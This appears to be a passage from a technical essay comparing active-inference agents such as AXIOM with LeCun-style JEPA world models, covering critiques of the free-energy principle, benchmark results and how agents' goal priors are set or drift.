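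Defenders of the principle conceded a good deal to its critics. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critics' derivations "largely correct" on two points but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the version based on momentary states doesn't suit some simple systems and conjectured that a version based on whole paths would restore the principle's scope. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledged an ambiguity in earlier papers and disputed the critics' treatment of surprise and free energy, but said the critique had improved the field's understanding of the principle.

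Working with paths does help with memory. Someone who knows the whole history of the robot's sensor readings and actions would learn little more about the egg from the robot's computer, so a blanket can separate the histories even where none separates the momentary states. According to an overview on LessWrong, some newer versions also drop the assumption of a steady state and allow the blanket to move. A moving blanket could suit a robot that picks up a tool and uses it as part of its arm. These changes make the principle more plausible by extending it to more systems.

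### Boundaries in models and in the world

Even a valid Markov blanket may not be a real boundary. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) argues that the literature conflates two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for working with a statistical model, because it shows which variables an analyst can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be the actual boundary of an agent, and claiming that one exists requires strong further assumptions.

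A Pearl blanket in a model of a robot does not determine where the robot ends. An engineer modeling navigation might treat the gripper as part of the robot, while another modeling grasping might treat it as an object that the controller has to move. Both models can have Pearl blankets, but in different places.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the distinction is useful but propose a continuum between the two readings. This seems reasonable, though a claim nearer the realist end would still need more evidence than a model that fits. Spector and Graham (2022) raise a related problem in another commentary. Free energy is powerful in physics because a few bulk quantities, such as temperature, can summarise vast numbers of microscopic ones, but Friston's principle doesn't identify either kind of quantity.

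Ramstead and colleagues argue in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the free-energy principle involves two levels of modelling. Scientists use the principle as a map of a system, and the system itself behaves as if it were a map. This distinction answers the charge that the principle's proponents mistake their equations for the world, but it leaves open where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. For artificial agents, engineers can usually settle that from the wiring diagram.

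### A principle that no experiment can refute

Andrews (2021) argues in *The math is not the territory* that the free-energy principle is a mathematical structure, not a theory or even a model. Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra later used equivalent ones to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic multiplied when fishing stopped during the First World War. The equations become a model of chemicals or fish only when a scientist interprets them that way, and data can't contradict them until then.

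Andrews calls the free-energy principle "an empty formalism" but doesn't consider this a fault. On this view, asking whether the principle is true is a category mistake. This would explain how researchers have used it to support opposing theories, such as that the mind is confined to the brain and that it extends into the world.

Ramstead and colleagues take a similar view. They distinguish a description of motion, such as Kepler's ellipses, from a mechanics that explains it, such as Newton's laws, and they place a principle above both. For instance, Newton's laws follow from the principle of stationary action, but physicists have to specify a system's energies before they can predict anything, and experiments test those specifics. They intend Bayesian mechanics to relate to the free-energy principle as Newtonian mechanics relates to stationary action.

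Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, compare trying to falsify the free-energy principle to trying to falsify calculus. They concede that the specific model does "most of the heavy lifting" in an explanation. *On Bayesian Mechanics* discusses the principle as "vacuously true" for all sorts of objects. It argues that covering both brains and stones is an advantage, because both should obey the same physics.

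Treating the free-energy principle as mathematics, like calculus, is a good answer to the complaint that it is unscientific because it can't be falsified. But the principle fits every possible behaviour, so it can't be evidence that a robot will behave well, just as calculus alone can't show that one bridge design is better than another.

The remaining question is whether the free-energy principle is useful. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) compares it with Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in physics. Both follow logically from their premises, but physicists who avoid Noether's theorem end up repeating its proof. Byrnes has never found a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the principle than without it.

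Byrnes's best example is a thermostat, which in the language of active inference "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, or if the heater runs only when two thermostats both call for heat. Anyone who thinks of the device as a feedback controller can answer quickly, but describing it in terms of predictions makes the questions harder. Byrnes once designed a control system with several interacting loops, and reports that knowing about active inference would not have helped.

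The thermostat example is less convincing for a robot that doesn't know which room the egg is in. Unlike a thermostat, the robot has uncertain beliefs that it could improve by looking around, and active inference has a method for calculating the value of doing so.

Byrnes also objects to treating perception and action as one process. After a failed prediction, an agent can see what it should have predicted, but after a poor action it can't see which action would have been better. This is a strong objection to using one learning rule for both, but it matters less for the planners described earlier, which compare actions by simulating them.

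*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) offers DishBrain as a case where the principle helped. Drawing on active inference, researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong and reported apparent learning within five minutes. The experiment is evidence that active inference can suggest worthwhile experiments, but not that the principle itself is true, because the researchers could have blamed their model of the neurons if the neurons had learned nothing. The reply also calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency but still useful, like Newtonian mechanics.

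*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) defends the free-energy principle on the right grounds for a mathematical tool, its usefulness in physics. It argues that the principle makes some problems easier to solve by keeping track of how a model depends on the thing it describes.

Ramstead worked at VERSES when he wrote the 2022 papers and later co-founded Noumenal Labs. In the abstract for his September 2026 talk (University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture*, 2026), he acknowledges that the free-energy principle "has yet to live up to the hype" in some respects and asks whether it is "too good to be true, or too true to be good". Supporters have presented it as an empirical principle, a new physics, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and he finds it difficult to see how it could be all of these at once.

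### The consequence for engineering

Engineers can adopt active inference without deriving it from physics, so the errors in the derivation don't weaken the design. Biehl and colleagues note that their criticisms don't affect work that starts by assuming an agent that minimises free energy.

Even a correct proof of the free-energy principle wouldn't be a reason to prefer active inference. If Aguilera and colleagues are right that few systems meet the principle's conditions, it probably doesn't describe a robot with a one-way loop. If the newer versions succeed in covering everything that persists within a boundary, they also cover LeCun's agent and ordinary reinforcement learners.

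The free-energy principle would apply to a robot holding a knife whether or not the robot has a guardrail that makes it avoid people. The two versions have the same sensors and motors and may last equally long. The principle describes each as minimising free energy, but under a different generative model, so it gives no reason to prefer the version that avoids people.

The word "preference" can hide the difference between what a system tends to do and what its designer wants. In the physics, the generative model is the probability distribution over the states or paths of the system itself, and a preferred state is one that the system tends to occupy. Andrews compares this kind of preference to saying that a ball likes to roll downhill. In an active inference program, P* encodes the outcomes that a designer wants. If a robot keeps dropping eggs, broken eggs are among its preferred outcomes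 in the physical sense, even if P* assigns them very little probability. An engineer can find out how far the robot's behaviour departs from P* only by studying that particular robot.

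## What each kind of agent has been shown to do

If theory cannot predict how well a particular robot will behave, engineers have to test the two designs in experiments. So far, the best-known active inference agents have played small video games, while planners built on JEPAs have moved robot arms. Their scores cannot be ranked directly, so any comparison depends on how hard each task was, what the agent knew beforehand and which methods it was tested against.

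### Deep active inference

The simulated rats in the T-maze had models small enough to write out as tables. A camera image has too many possible values for that, so deep active inference replaces the tables with neural networks. One network turns an image into a belief about the hidden state, and another predicts how the state will change after each action. In many versions, a third network reconstructs the image from the state, which lets the agent measure how well its belief explains what it saw.

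Arnez and Gomez-Villa point to two examples of deep active inference. Monte-Carlo deep active inference (2020) estimates the value of plans by sampling possible futures. Contrastive Active Inference (2021) trains a network to tell true pairs of states and observations from false ones, instead of reconstructing the observations. They also note that Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents, imagines and scores futures in much the same way, though it isn't described in terms of free energy. If a deep active inference agent does well, this may be partly because of the methods it shares with Dreamer.

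Friston and researchers at VERSES instead kept probability distributions that a person can read and looked for ways to build bigger models out of them.

### Renormalising generative models

In physics, renormalising means describing a system at coarser and coarser scales while keeping the properties of interest. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026) explains how this works for an agent's model. The algorithm groups neighbouring patterns, turns each repeated combination into a single coarser state, then repeats the process one level up. It also groups patterns in time, so a short sequence at one level becomes a single event at the next.

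Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, first tried this on handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection that LeCun helped to create. The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each 32 × 32 image into patches and summarise every patch with a few numbers, each rounded to one of seven levels.
2. Join neighbouring patches into groups of four and create a state for every combination that occurs in the training images.
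3. Repeat until one group covers the whole image.
4. Link the states of that last group to the ten digits.

The model built its structure from 13 images of each digit. It then went through 10,000 training images once and learned from about a fifth of them, skipping those that added no information. It correctly identified the digits in 95.1% of 1,000 new images, and in 99.8% of the half that fit the model best.

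The second figure reflects a useful ability, because a system that can detect when an image doesn't look much like a digit can flag it for help. But the first figure is low for this test. LeCun's convolutional networks scored above 99% in 1998, although they learned from 60,000 images. Friston and colleagues explain that they "refrain from benchmarking" because their aim is to maximise model evidence. They also call it self-evident that their methods generally need fewer samples than existing machine learning, but they can't establish this without benchmarks.

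Friston and colleagues then applied the method to a simple version of Pong, making unusually direct use of the idea that an agent's goals are the outcomes it expects. A program played 21,280 frames at random, and they selected 1,024 of these, in stretches that started from a rewarded outcome, ended with the bat hitting the ball and contained no misses. Building a model from the selected frames took about 18 seconds on a personal computer. Because the model was built only from successful play, it could predict only successful play, and the agent played by making those predictions come true.

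The count of 1,024 frames understates how much data the method needed, because finding those frames took all 21,280. The method also needs random play to succeed sometimes. That happens often enough in Pong. But if the first reward in a game required 20 correct choices in a row from three options each, random play would reach it about once in 3.5 billion attempts, and the agent would have no successful stretches to learn from.

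### AXIOM's object model

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) concede in *AXIOM* that researchers had mostly confined active inference to small tasks with carefully designed priors. Their agent, also called AXIOM, learns to play several video games from pixels, without a neural network. Its world model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model represents data as coming from several sources. For example, it could represent the heights of people in a playground with one bell curve for adults and another for children.

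- The slot mixture model finds objects. It treats each pixel as five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and assigns it to an object, which is a blob with one colour, a position and a size.
- The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one falling bomb applies to the next.
- The transition mixture model is a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left. Each is a linear rule, x_t = D x_(t−1) + b, where x describes the object and D and b define the motion. All objects share the library.
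- The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion an object will follow next and what reward will come, given the object's position, speed and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

In Pong, for example, the recurrent model detects when the ball is close to a paddle and switches the ball's motion from one straight line to another. This lets the agent represent a bounce even though every motion in its library is linear.

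AXIOM starts with almost no components and adds them as it plays. It calculates how well each existing component explains each new piece of data. If no component scores above a threshold, the agent creates a new one from that single event. For example, when a ball drops off the bottom left of the screen and the agent loses a point, that event gets its own component. The next ball drops off in the middle, and that event gets one too.

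Without merging, the recurrent model would accumulate a separate component for each event, such as the ball dropping in a particular place. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tests whether it can merge pairs of components, up to 2,000 pairs at a time. It generates data from the model and keeps a merger if the simpler model accounts for the next reward and motion at least as well. After enough mergers, one component covers the whole bottom edge, and the agent predicts that it will lose a point wherever the ball drops, including places where it has never dropped.

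To plan, the agent simulates sequences of actions 32 steps ahead. A game with five possible actions has 5^32 such sequences, or about 2 × 10^22, so AXIOM tries 512 of them. It draws half from the actions that worked best in recent planning and most of the rest at random, and it always includes its previous best plan. It simulates each sequence three times and calculates

score = Σ_τ 0.99^τ × (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain)

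where τ counts the steps ahead. Then it takes the first action of the best plan and starts again. The information here concerns the parameters of the recurrent model, and the predicted reward takes the place of a goal prior.

The engineers chose two numbers in this formula. The 0.99 makes later results count slightly less. The 0.1 makes one point in the game count as much as learning the results of 14 coin tosses. AXIOM therefore has a hand-tuned exploration bonus, which expected free energy should make unnecessary.

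### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they introduced in the same paper. Most resemble old arcade games. Bounce is like Pong, Impact is like Breakout, and in Explode the player catches bombs in a bucket. The player gains one point for a success and loses one for a failure. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game, and the researchers repeated every run ten times.

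AXIOM's two rivals were BBF and DreamerV3. BBF ("bigger, better, faster") is a reinforcement learning agent without a world model, designed to learn Atari games from little play. DreamerV3 learns a world model with neural networks and trains its behaviour inside it. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, reports that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning.

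The table gives the average total reward. The last three columns show variants of AXIOM: one without mergers, one without the information term, and one in which the engineers set the distance at which objects interact instead of having AXIOM learn it.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No mergers | No information term | Distance set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 | −76 |
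| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 | −38 |

AXIOM beat both rivals on six games and tied with one of them on two more. Its lead was far larger than the variation between runs on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, while the ranges overlapped on Bounce and Impact. The paper's text describes AXIOM's reward as higher or on par in every game, but according to its own figures, AXIOM scored lower than both rivals on Cross and Drive.

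AXIOM's advantage on its best games lasted beyond the early steps. Heins and colleagues gave BBF and DreamerV3 100,000 steps on Hunt and Gold. On Hunt, BBF needed all 100,000 to match the performance AXIOM had reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. Both improved on Gold but levelled off below AXIOM.

AXIOM is also small. It has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On the same type of graphics processor, AXIOM and BBF each took about half an hour to play 10,000 steps, and DreamerV3 took two and a half hours. Updating AXIOM's model takes 18 milliseconds per step, but planning each action takes 252 to 534 milliseconds, because at the full setting the agent simulates about 49,000 steps for each one it plays.

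### Where the advantage comes from

Removing the mergers cut the score on Gold from 190 to 45 and on Hunt from 206 to 48. The player roams freely in both games, so an agent that can't generalise from one part of the screen to another has to learn about each spot separately.

Removing the information term raised AXIOM's score on eight of the ten games, and the average across all ten rose from 71 to 85. Heins and colleagues explain that a collision is informative the first few times, so a curious agent seeks out collisions, which lose points. They expect curiosity to help in games that are harder to explore. They may well be right, but expected free energy's reward for information can't explain AXIOM's lead over its rivals in this experiment, because the lead is bigger without that reward.

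The game Cross complicates this because its scores are misleading. The player has to cross a road full of traffic. The variant without the information term earned the best score, −7, because it stopped trying to cross after the first few collisions. Like the rat that never left its starting point, it avoided anything unpleasant but achieved nothing. The full agent kept trying and lost 68 points.

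The mergers, though a sensible simplification, made AXIOM perform worse on Cross. Once it had merged its experiences of moving up safely into one familiar component, it had little left to learn from moving up, and the cars offered the most to learn. Without mergers, each position further up still counted as new, so the agent explored towards the far side. What an active inference agent explores therefore depends on how its model divides up the world.

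### What the designers supplied

AXIOM's designers built in the assumptions that scenes consist of objects, that objects move in simple ways, and that what happens to an object depends mainly on its nearest neighbour. They also set dozens of numerical parameters, such as the probability that an object on the screen will vanish in the next frame (1%). Heins and colleagues say the main limitation of the work is that engineers wrote the core priors instead of the agent discovering them.

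The last column of the table indicates how much such knowledge helps. When the engineers set the interaction distance by hand for each game, AXIOM's average score rose from 71 to 94, a larger gain than curiosity produced, and it beat both rivals on all ten games, including Cross and Drive.

The same team designed the games, with help from a large language model. All ten have plain coloured shapes that move along continuous paths and only occasionally interact, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM. Heins and colleagues acknowledge this and say they simplified the graphics to concentrate on movement and control. Still, BBF and DreamerV3 used general-purpose designs and mostly published settings. They also received smaller versions of the images, 84 × 84 and 96 × 96 pixels, while AXIOM received the full 210 × 160.

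VERSES also commissioned the outside validation, from a consultancy called Soothsayer Analytics. Such a check can confirm that the code produces the reported scores, but it doesn't make the choice of games more neutral. Publishing the code and the games, as VERSES did, is more useful because sceptics can test the agent on games beyond the original ten.

In February 2024, VERSES had announced a more demanding plan, to compete on Atari 100k. This standard benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games that the competitors didn't write. Five months later, *From pixels to planning* presented "Atari-like" games with no comparisons. In May 2025, the AXIOM paper used Gameworld and listed Atari among the more complex domains for future work. In June 2026, VERSES announced the end of its AI work. The change of benchmark doesn't invalidate the Gameworld results,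 but Gameworld is an easier test than the one VERSES had planned.

One of AXIOM's strengths, independent of the benchmark, is that a person can look inside the model and see where it locates each object and where on the screen it predicts a loss of points. Heins and colleagues used this when they changed all the colours halfway through a game. AXIOM at first treated the recoloured objects as new, and its score dropped before recovering. They then set the identity model to ignore colour, which removed the drop in games such as Explode, where the objects have different shapes, but made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, where good and bad objects share a shape. Few world models allow this sort of repair. Of the 163 systems in Wang and colleagues' survey, only six let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model is running.

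### Robots

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), also at VERSES, applied active inference to household robots in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*. In Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes, a wheeled robot with one arm had to tidy a house, prepare groceries or set a table. A high-level model chose the next skill, such as picking something up, and a lower-level controller moved the whole body. The high-level model could detect a failed grasp and try again. The team reported higher success rates than the baselines on all three tasks, with no offline training.

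The robot needed no training because its designers had supplied the skills and the structure of the model. The study is therefore good evidence that active inference can coordinate a long task and recover from errors, but it provides little evidence about learning. Neither study showed an agent learning most of its model in a complicated world, because AXIOM did so in a very simple one and the Habitat robot used a model that people had largely written.

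The strongest robot result for LeCun's approach relied on much more data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze its encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and data on the arms' movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how an action will change the scene. They tested it on real arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data.

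The planner received its goals as pictures. For moving a cup, the three pictures showed the gripper holding the cup, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. At each step the planner generated 800 candidate actions, predicted the result of each and measured the distance between that result and the current goal picture. It refined the candidates ten times and carried out the best. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating demonstrations, did so in 15% and 10%.

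The robot took about 16 seconds to choose each action, so planning an 18-action trial to move a cup took nearly five minutes. That is too slow for a kitchen, but much faster than planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. When the same researchers used Cosmos, each action took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates, and the arm never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting every pixel wastes a planner's computation.

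The experiment tested only part of his design. People chose the intermediate goal pictures, so the model did no hierarchical planning. The planner minimized only distance to the goal and had no guardrails, so the result does not show whether guardrails work. The planner was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before settling on one.

LeWorldModel is a smaller model that, according to Arnez and Gomez-Villa, was the first JEPA world model to train stably from raw pixels with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), who built it, report that it has about 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. They also report that it plans up to 48 times faster than world models based on large pretrained encoders, with competitive results on a range of simulated control tasks. The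 speed matters a good deal because V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan, although LeWorldModel's tasks were simpler and involved no real robot.

These systems plan in similar ways. V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel both use the cross-entropy method, in which the planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. AXIOM's planner uses a variant of this method. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about different world models than about rival theories of action. The experiments also cover few systems of either kind. Only five of the 163 in Wang and colleagues' survey are JEPAs.

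### Obstacles to scaling

The textbook active inference agent scores every possible policy, which is feasible in a T-maze but not in a video game, where there are too many. Scoring only a sample of policies works when many of them are good enough. AXIOM did about as well with 64 samples as with 512, which suggests that many policies work well enough in the games it played. Neither sample size would be enough for a task in which only one action sequence in a billion succeeds.

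Because AXIOM samples fixed sequences of actions, it can't plan to read a sign and then act on what it reads. Agents that use sophisticated inference can, but the published examples use small grid worlds. AXIOM can manage without this ability because it replans at every step and can see the whole screen.

Renormalising models ease the problem by shortening the plan. Each state at one level produces two successive states at the level below, so a state ten levels up represents 1,024 steps. An agent can then choose among a few long events instead of a huge number of short actions, but only events that resemble ones it has already compressed.

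Inference is the next difficulty. The usual way to keep it manageable is message passing on a factor graph, a diagram that connects each unknown quantity only to those it directly depends on. Each part of the graph summarises its information and passes the summary to its neighbours. The small model with 80 unknowns needed a sum of 10^80 terms, but if the unknowns form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, 79 messages of about 100 multiplications each give the exact answer. The world doesn't have such a simple structure. If one quantity depends on eight others, its probability table has a billion entries, and if the connections form loops, message passing can count the same evidence twice.

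Engineers respond by approximating. AXIOM, for instance, treats its beliefs about different objects as independent. Suppose a robot knows that an egg is in exactly one of two cupboards. If its beliefs about the cupboards have to be independent, giving each a probability of 0.5 would allow for two eggs or none. The model rules out both, so the free energy would be infinite. The free energy is lowest, at 0.693 above the surprise, when the robot is certain that the egg is in one particular cupboard, chosen arbitrarily. It then sees no value in opening a door to check. The approximation that makes inference tractable can thus remove the curiosity that was supposed to be active inference's main advantage.

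The hardest obstacle is the structure of the model. AXIOM infers how many objects and kinds of motion there are, but only within a template that defines an object as a patch of one colour. Heins and colleagues have tested it only on plain shapes. It would probably split a patterned tablecloth into dozens of objects, and a short list of linear rules would not describe the motion of a crumpled one well. They hope to learn such templates from data. A JEPA already does something like that, which is why it needs a million hours of video and why the result is hard to interpret.

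De Vries proposes reactive message passing as an engineering solution to the problem of inference. In a conventional program, each part of the model updates on a central schedule. In his scheme, a node in the graph sends a message whenever something relevant to it changes. In his example, a football robot could update its estimate of the ball as soon as a camera frame arrives, without waiting for the rest of its model. If the battery runs low, the robot sends fewer messages and works with rougher beliefs. If a player leaves the pitch, the robot can remove that part of the graph and continue. Several robots can also form a larger agent by exchanging the same kind of messages that each robot uses internally.

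Reactive message passing can stop early, which suits machines that face deadlines and would improve on an arm that freezes for 16 seconds between movements. A planner that samples can also stop early and act on the best plan it has found so far, but reactive message passing extends this flexibility to perception and learning. It doesn't determine which objects or dependencies to put in the graph, and without benchmarks, no one knows how rough the beliefs become when time is short.

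### Beside language-model agents

Language models have become capable agents by a third route. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 on its tasks, which mostly involve software. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

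Neither AXIOM nor V-JEPA 2-AC could begin such a task, because neither can read the instructions. Language models can do a far wider range of things, and nothing in the experiments on either design suggests that it will soon catch up. The METR results further weaken Dawid and LeCun's objection that language models can't plan, at least for work on a computer.

Language models' success at coding doesn't show that the same approach will work for robots. They are trained on an enormous amount of human-written code, but there is no comparable record of how a robot should handle every object in an unfamiliar kitchen. AXIOM and V-JEPA 2-AC have had modest success, but they address how to act when such records are scarce.

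### What learning from few samples demonstrates

Supporters of active inference often treat sample efficiency as a sign of general intelligence, because people also learn new games in minutes. The comparison has some force, since an agent that needs millions of attempts to learn each task won't cope well when it keeps meeting new ones.

The number of samples an agent needs depends on what it knows at the start. A program with the rules of Pong written into it needs no samples at all, and nobody would call it intelligent. François Chollet made this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills across a range of tasks, after allowing for its built-in knowledge and previous experience. By that standard, AXIOM gets credit for learning in 10,000 steps but loses some for its hand-written assumptions about objects. V-JEPA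 2-AC needed no practice in the two laboratories, but it had already been trained on more than a century of video. Language models can also learn a task from a handful of examples, after training on a large part of the internet.

It is fair to build knowledge of objects into these agents. Evolution presumably gave people some too, which is the precedent Heins and colleagues cite. But people's knowledge has proved useful in a wider range of situations. A child's understanding of solid objects helps with balls, cups, doors and other children, while AXIOM's has been used in ten games of coloured shapes, and in two of those AXIOM did worse than agents without such built-in knowledge.

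Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a suitable test. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and it scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. Success there would mean more than success on Gameworld, because developers can't fit an agent's assumptions to games they haven't seen. AXIOM in its present form would probably struggle, because it learns from points won and lost along the way and assumes that objects glide, fall and bounce. A puzzle may give no sign of progress until it is solved, and may depend on a rule that has nothing to do with motion.

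## Setting, reading and changing the goals

AXIOM's goals came from the points in each game, and V-JEPA 2-AC's came from pictures. A household robot will usually have neither, so people must specify its goals and later check that it is pursuing them. Supporters of active inference argue that this is easier when the goal is a prior, because people can write preferences as probabilities, read them, and edit them without changing the rest of the model.

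### Where goal priors come from

The simplest method is to write P* by hand. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, did this for a frozen lake, a 3 × 3 grid where an agent has to find a Frisbee without falling into a hole. They set the log-preference at 4 for a good score and −4 for a bad one. P* therefore makes finding the Frisbee about 3,000 (e^8) times as probable as falling in.

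Engineers can also use a snapshot of the desired state of the world as the preferred observation. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia et al., 2022) describes this as convenient but rare in practice, because camera images are hard to match. A robot whose P* is a photograph of a tidy kitchen might treat evening light as a departure from its goal. Engineers can instead define P* over the agent's internal states, or reuse the reward that comes with a reinforcement learning environment, along with any faults in that reward.

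Hand-written priors work badly when the route to a goal first leads away from it. This happens in the mountain-car problem, where the usual P* is a bell curve centred on the hilltop. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, therefore trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert runs. The network gives a different P* for each current observation, p(o_(t+1)|o_t), which is roughly what an expert would see next.

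Agents with the bell curve learned little on mountain car, while agents with the expert prior learned to reach the top. Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from experts. It did better than maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. It matched behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, on mountain car but did worse on a pole-balancing task. Both tasks are simple, and the researchers found the training unstable. The method also can't separate what an expert wanted from what the expert happened to see, so a robot that learned from a cook who always left the radio on might come to prefer kitchens with music.

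The right goal can also depend on how long people wait before judging the result. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* gives the example of an agent that teaches someone to use a system. The benefit may appear only after many sessions, but the agent needs preferences that distinguish good actions from bad ones within a single session.

### Goals that drift towards the familiar

An agent can also learn P* from its own experience. In a further experiment on the frozen lake, Sajid and colleagues removed all the preferences and let the agents build new ones by counting:

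P*(o) = n(o) / Σ n

where n(o) is a small starting count plus the number of times the agent has observed o. Some agents happened to reach the Frisbee repeatedly and came to prefer it. Others kept falling into the hole and came to prefer that. In a version where the agents were also learning about the lake, they went straight to the hole after five episodes. The paper describes such an agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

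This happens because each visit makes the next one more likely. Suppose the hole and the Frisbee both start with a count of 1, so P* gives each 0.5. After three accidental falls, P* gives the hole 0.8 and the Frisbee 0.2, a difference in log-preference of 1.39. The agent now has a reason to enter the hole on purpose, and each time it does, the hole's count rises again. After 100 falls, a designer would have to add more than 100 to the Frisbee's count to make it the favourite again, so the goal gets harder to correct the longer the agent runs.

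*Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) introduces Pepper, which extends the method to agents that see images. The agent first learns a world model by exploring, and the researchers then freeze the model. After each later episode, the agent adds the states or rewards it encountered to its preference counts and uses the new P* to plan the next episode.

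On an unchanging frozen lake, Pepper agents settled in a small area. Agents whose lake changed every 20 steps kept exploring, but when it changed at every step, they went back to heading for one of two familiar places. In a three-dimensional room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall didn't move. The researchers attribute this to how quickly counts for grey walls built up, how few different states the room had, and how well the model could predict them.

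The wall is similar to a dark room, which attracts only agents whose priors favour it. The Pepper paper, which Friston co-wrote, shows how an agent can acquire such priors without anyone choosing them. It acknowledges that without a specified reward, designers "forego control over the agent's behaviour", and advises against using Pepper in autonomous vehicles unless people establish precise preferences under supervision.

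The 2019 paper by Sajid and colleagues instead counts an agent as successful if it learns and maintains a consistent set of behaviours, so an agent that prefers holes qualifies. That definition may suit a biologist who wants to explain how an animal settles into a niche, but it would not suit someone who wants a robot to fetch Frisbees.

### Four ways to write the same goal

The shape of P* can change what an agent does and learns, even when the goal is the same. Torresan and colleagues tested this in a 3 × 3 grid with no obstacles, where agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see which square they were on but had to learn where each action led.

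The experiment varied P* in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several, with more on the squares nearer the target. Some agents had a single P* for the final goal. Others had a separate P* for every time step, which marked out a route through intermediate squares, a method the researchers call goal shaping.

Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes. Each episode had five time steps, so an agent could make four moves. Each move could go in any of four directions, which gave 256 possible policies. Only six of them reached the target, each by combining two moves down and two to the right.

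| Goal prior | How many of the ten agents reached the target |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All of them in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Usually all after episode 17, with lapses in several episodes |
| Soft, final goal only | At least six in most episodes, after a sharp drop near episode 50 |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

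Without intermediate goals, the soft-goal agents were at the target 15% of the time and the hard-goal agents 14.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps. An agent could reach the target only on the last of an episode's five steps, so the maximum is 20%, and the figures correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes.

The most successful agents, those with intermediate goals, learned the least about the grid. Once they had found their prescribed route, they kept to it and had few chances to learn what other actions did. The agents with only a final goal made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but didn't test this. A detailed P* therefore gives a designer tighter control while the world stays as expected, but the designer has to know a good route in advance.

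The experiment also exposed a fault in how agents score plans they haven't tried. Suppose P* gives 0.92 to the target and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. An agent that knows a correct route knows it will pass through three other squares first. Each of those steps has a risk of 4.61 and the last has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.90. The agent may have no idea where an unfamiliar plan leads and give every square a probability of 1/9 at each step. The risk is then only 1.91 per step, or 7.62 in total, so the agent scores the unfamiliar plan as better than the correct route.

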